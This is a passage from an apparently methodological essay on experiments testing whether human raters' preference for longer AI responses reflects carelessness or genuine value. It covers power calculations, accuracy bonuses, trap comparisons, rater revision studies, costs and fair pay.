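where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 ordinary pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each cell needs about 1,250 judgments. A correlation of 0.05 is roughly what we would expect if two-thirds of raters had a pull within 0.5 of the average. Beck and colleagues planned for a multiplier of 1.25, which would give 800.

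Pairs also differ, so the bonus might weaken the pull a lot for recipes and hardly at all for legal questions. To detect a change of 0.25, the standard error has to be about 0.25/2.8, or 0.089. If the effect of the bonus varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, this variation adds a component of 0.3/√60, or 0.039, to the standard error with 60 pairs. That is 19% of the allowed variance, which raises the requirement to about 1,540 judgments per cell. With 11 pairs, this variation alone would push the standard error above 0.089, however many raters took part.

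Finally, the developer has to estimate β instead of assuming that it stays at 1. If raters normally get the ten test comparisons right 88% of the time, the extra uncertainty raises the requirement to roughly 1,950 ordinary judgments per cell. With a third pay level there are six cells, so the experiment needs 11,700 judgments from 585 raters.

Some people will drop out. In a study of writing style, *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), 32 people started and 24 finished. At that rate, the developer would have to recruit 780 people. That study also excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The developer should instead keep everyone assigned to a pay level and use the checks only to measure care. If the bonus makes careless people pay attention, more of them will pass the check at $5 than at $0, and excluding those who fail would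 make the groups no longer comparable.

### What different results would mean

In the next table, "pull" means the effect of length in the ordinary pairs after correcting for any change in β. The "trap gap" is the difference in accuracy between traps where the longer response is correct and traps where the shorter one is, with the same correction.

| Result as pay rises | What it supports | What it leaves open |
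|---|---|---|
| Pull and trap gap both shrink | Part of the pull was a careless shortcut | Raters may have guessed that the scorers like short answers |
| Pull shrinks, trap gap doesn't | Raters changed what they reported or what they wanted | The traps may have been too hard for extra care to help |
| Pull stays the same, trap gap shrinks | The pull is more likely to be a value | It may be a mistake that careful reading doesn't correct |
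| Pull and trap gap both stay the same | Pay doesn't correct mistakes about length | The pull may be a bias or a value |
| Pull grows | Careful readers give more credit for extra text | The credit may be a value or a mistake |
| Pull shrinks from $0 to $1, then levels off | Larger bonuses would probably add little | The remaining pull may be a bias or a value |
| Test accuracy falls at $5 and nervousness rises | Pressure made judgments worse, so the $5 ratings are a poor guide | The bias may or may not have changed |
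| Nothing changes, including response times | Raters ignored the bonus or were already trying | The experiment says little about length |

The experiment can show that the pull "stays the same" only to within a margin of error. At the planned sample size, the 95% margin for the change in pull is about ±0.18, so even if the estimated change is zero, the pull could have fallen from 1.0 to 0.82.

To check whether raters were guessing what the scorers wanted, the developer could announce that the bonus has ended and then have them judge some earlier pairs again. If raters who had favoured short answers went back to long ones, they might have been guessing, or they might have stopped reading carefully once the bonus ended. Their response times could help distinguish the two explanations.

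### Cheaper ways to learn about a bias

Swapping the padding at a single pay level requires far fewer judgments. About 21 independent judgments of each version are enough to detect a pull of 1.0, while detecting a fall of 0.25 takes 640 per cell. A change a quarter as large requires 16 times as many judgments, and comparing two estimates nearly doubles that. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Swapping shows how strongly length affects ratings and which response wins apart from length, so a developer should do it before deciding whether the pull is worth investigating.

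Giving raters more time removes one cause of shortcuts without giving them a reason to guess what a scorer wants. But raters who are already confident in a wrong answer, as many of the students in Nairobi were, may not use the extra time.

Training can correct errors that neither time nor money affects, such as mistaking repetition for thoroughness. But it can also teach raters the trainer's taste, for example if they are taught that good answers are short. To avoid this, the developer could teach a random half of the raters only a skill, such as how to spot repeated claims, and compare their ratings with those of the other half.

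Experts already have such skills, and Goldin and Reck note that economists have used experts' choices as a guide to what other people would prefer. Experts can show whether a response is correct, which can't be learned from raising the stakes alone. But they may not share ordinary users' tastes, and the length of a response can still affect their judgments, as it did for the attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study.

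### Letting raters revise conflicting choices

Another approach is to show people that their choices conflict and ask what they want to do about it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried this with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between gambles. Participants first decided whether to let certain rules choose for them. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each of six such rules. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, and on average only 11% accepted these.

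Participants then made 33 choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Accepting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. Afterwards they saw each conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The conflicts were explained neutrally, and both original and revised decisions could count for payment.

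Participants' choices conflicted with the sensible rules 468 times. In 47% of these conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule, which suggests that they saw the choices as mistakes. They dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices in only 20% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%.

The result depends heavily on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to account for some people contributing many conflicts. People corrected their choices significantly more often for a sensible rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. When Bayle and colleagues tested this second rule on 451 new participants online, people corrected 21% of their violations on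 average, compared with 7% for its opposite. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of a more complicated rule, people changed their choices in 31% of conflicts for both the sensible rule and its opposite.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. The study used gambles where people might have a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret, and let participants review all their choices, including those that fitted the rules. About 70% of the clearly classifiable violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The paper also describes an experiment from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), in which people who saw two versions of the same problem together tended to revise their choices to agree with the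 rule. The way researchers present a conflict therefore seems to affect how people resolve it.

At the end of the stakes experiment, raters could revise their choices. Each would first judge a few earlier pairs again in the other version. If the pull were 1.0 and the two judgments were independent, a rater would choose the padded response both times in about 52% of pairs. The developer would then show the rater both choices, point out that only the padding had moved, and let the rater change either choice or keep both. A rater who settles on B in both versions has treated the effect of length as a mistake. A rater who keeps both choices and explains that the longer answer is easier to follow has given a reason to count that effect as a value.

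Letting raters revise their choices gives evidence of which preferences they endorse, whereas raising the stakes shows only whether their preferences change. Revision also corrects mistakes that raters make even when they read carefully, as long as they recognise those mistakes when they see the two choices together.

But raters may change a choice because they think the question implies that they should. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while people with high scores did both about equally often. To measure this tendency, the developer could include conflicts that raters have no reason to resolve, such as choosing A when B contains a factual error and B when A does. Raters who "correct" those choices are probably going along with the developer.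 The developer should also keep the number of conflicts small. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged people $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33% of first conflicts unresolved and 65% of last ones, which suggests they got tired.

### Cost and fairness

The study of writing style paid students $15 an hour. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* paid $12 an hour, the rate its recruitment site recommended and 1.6 times the US minimum wage, and paid more when the work took longer than expected. Paying 585 raters $15 each for an hour's work costs $8,775. If raters get 80% of the 16 known answers right, the average bonus is $12.80 at the $1 level and $64 at the $5 level. That brings the total to about $24,000, before platform fees and the cost of preparing the comparisons.

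The bonus has to be large relative to the wage. If raters can't tell which 16 of the 40 comparisons count, a $5 bonus is worth $2 on average for each comparison they judge correctly. At $15 an hour, an extra minute costs a rater 25 cents, so spending it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being correct by at least 12.5 percentage points. For a professional who earns $50 an hour, the extra minute would have to raise that chance by 42 points. A developer who tests crowdworkers can't assume that the same bonus would affect professionals similarly.

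Paying one rater $15 and another $79 for the same hour's work may seem unfair. The developer could instead give everyone the same expected pay and vary only how much of it depends on accuracy. Raters at the $0 level would receive a fixed $64 on top of their wage, and those at the $1 level a fixed $51.20 plus their bonus. This would raise the total to about $46,000. It would also improve the experiment by ruling out gratitude for better pay as a reason raters at the $5 level try harder.

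*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, recommends basing hourly rates on how long people take, paying more for complex items and avoiding excessive time caps. It also warns that relying too much on rewards can displace motives such as curiosity. Raters in this experiment should know before they agree to participate that chance decides their bonus. Their base pay should never depend on their answers, and the company should not use their mistakes or reports of nervousness when it assigns later work.

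A pilot could save most of the money. Suppose raters without accuracy pay get 40% of the traps wrong when the shorter response is correct, and a $5 bonus would lower this to 30%. Detecting that difference takes about 350 independent judgments at each pay level. After the same correction for clustering, this means about 50 raters per level, each judging ten of these traps mixed with ten where the longer response is correct. If the bonus shows no sign of reducing errors in this 100-rater pilot, the developer should try training or revision before paying for the full experiment.
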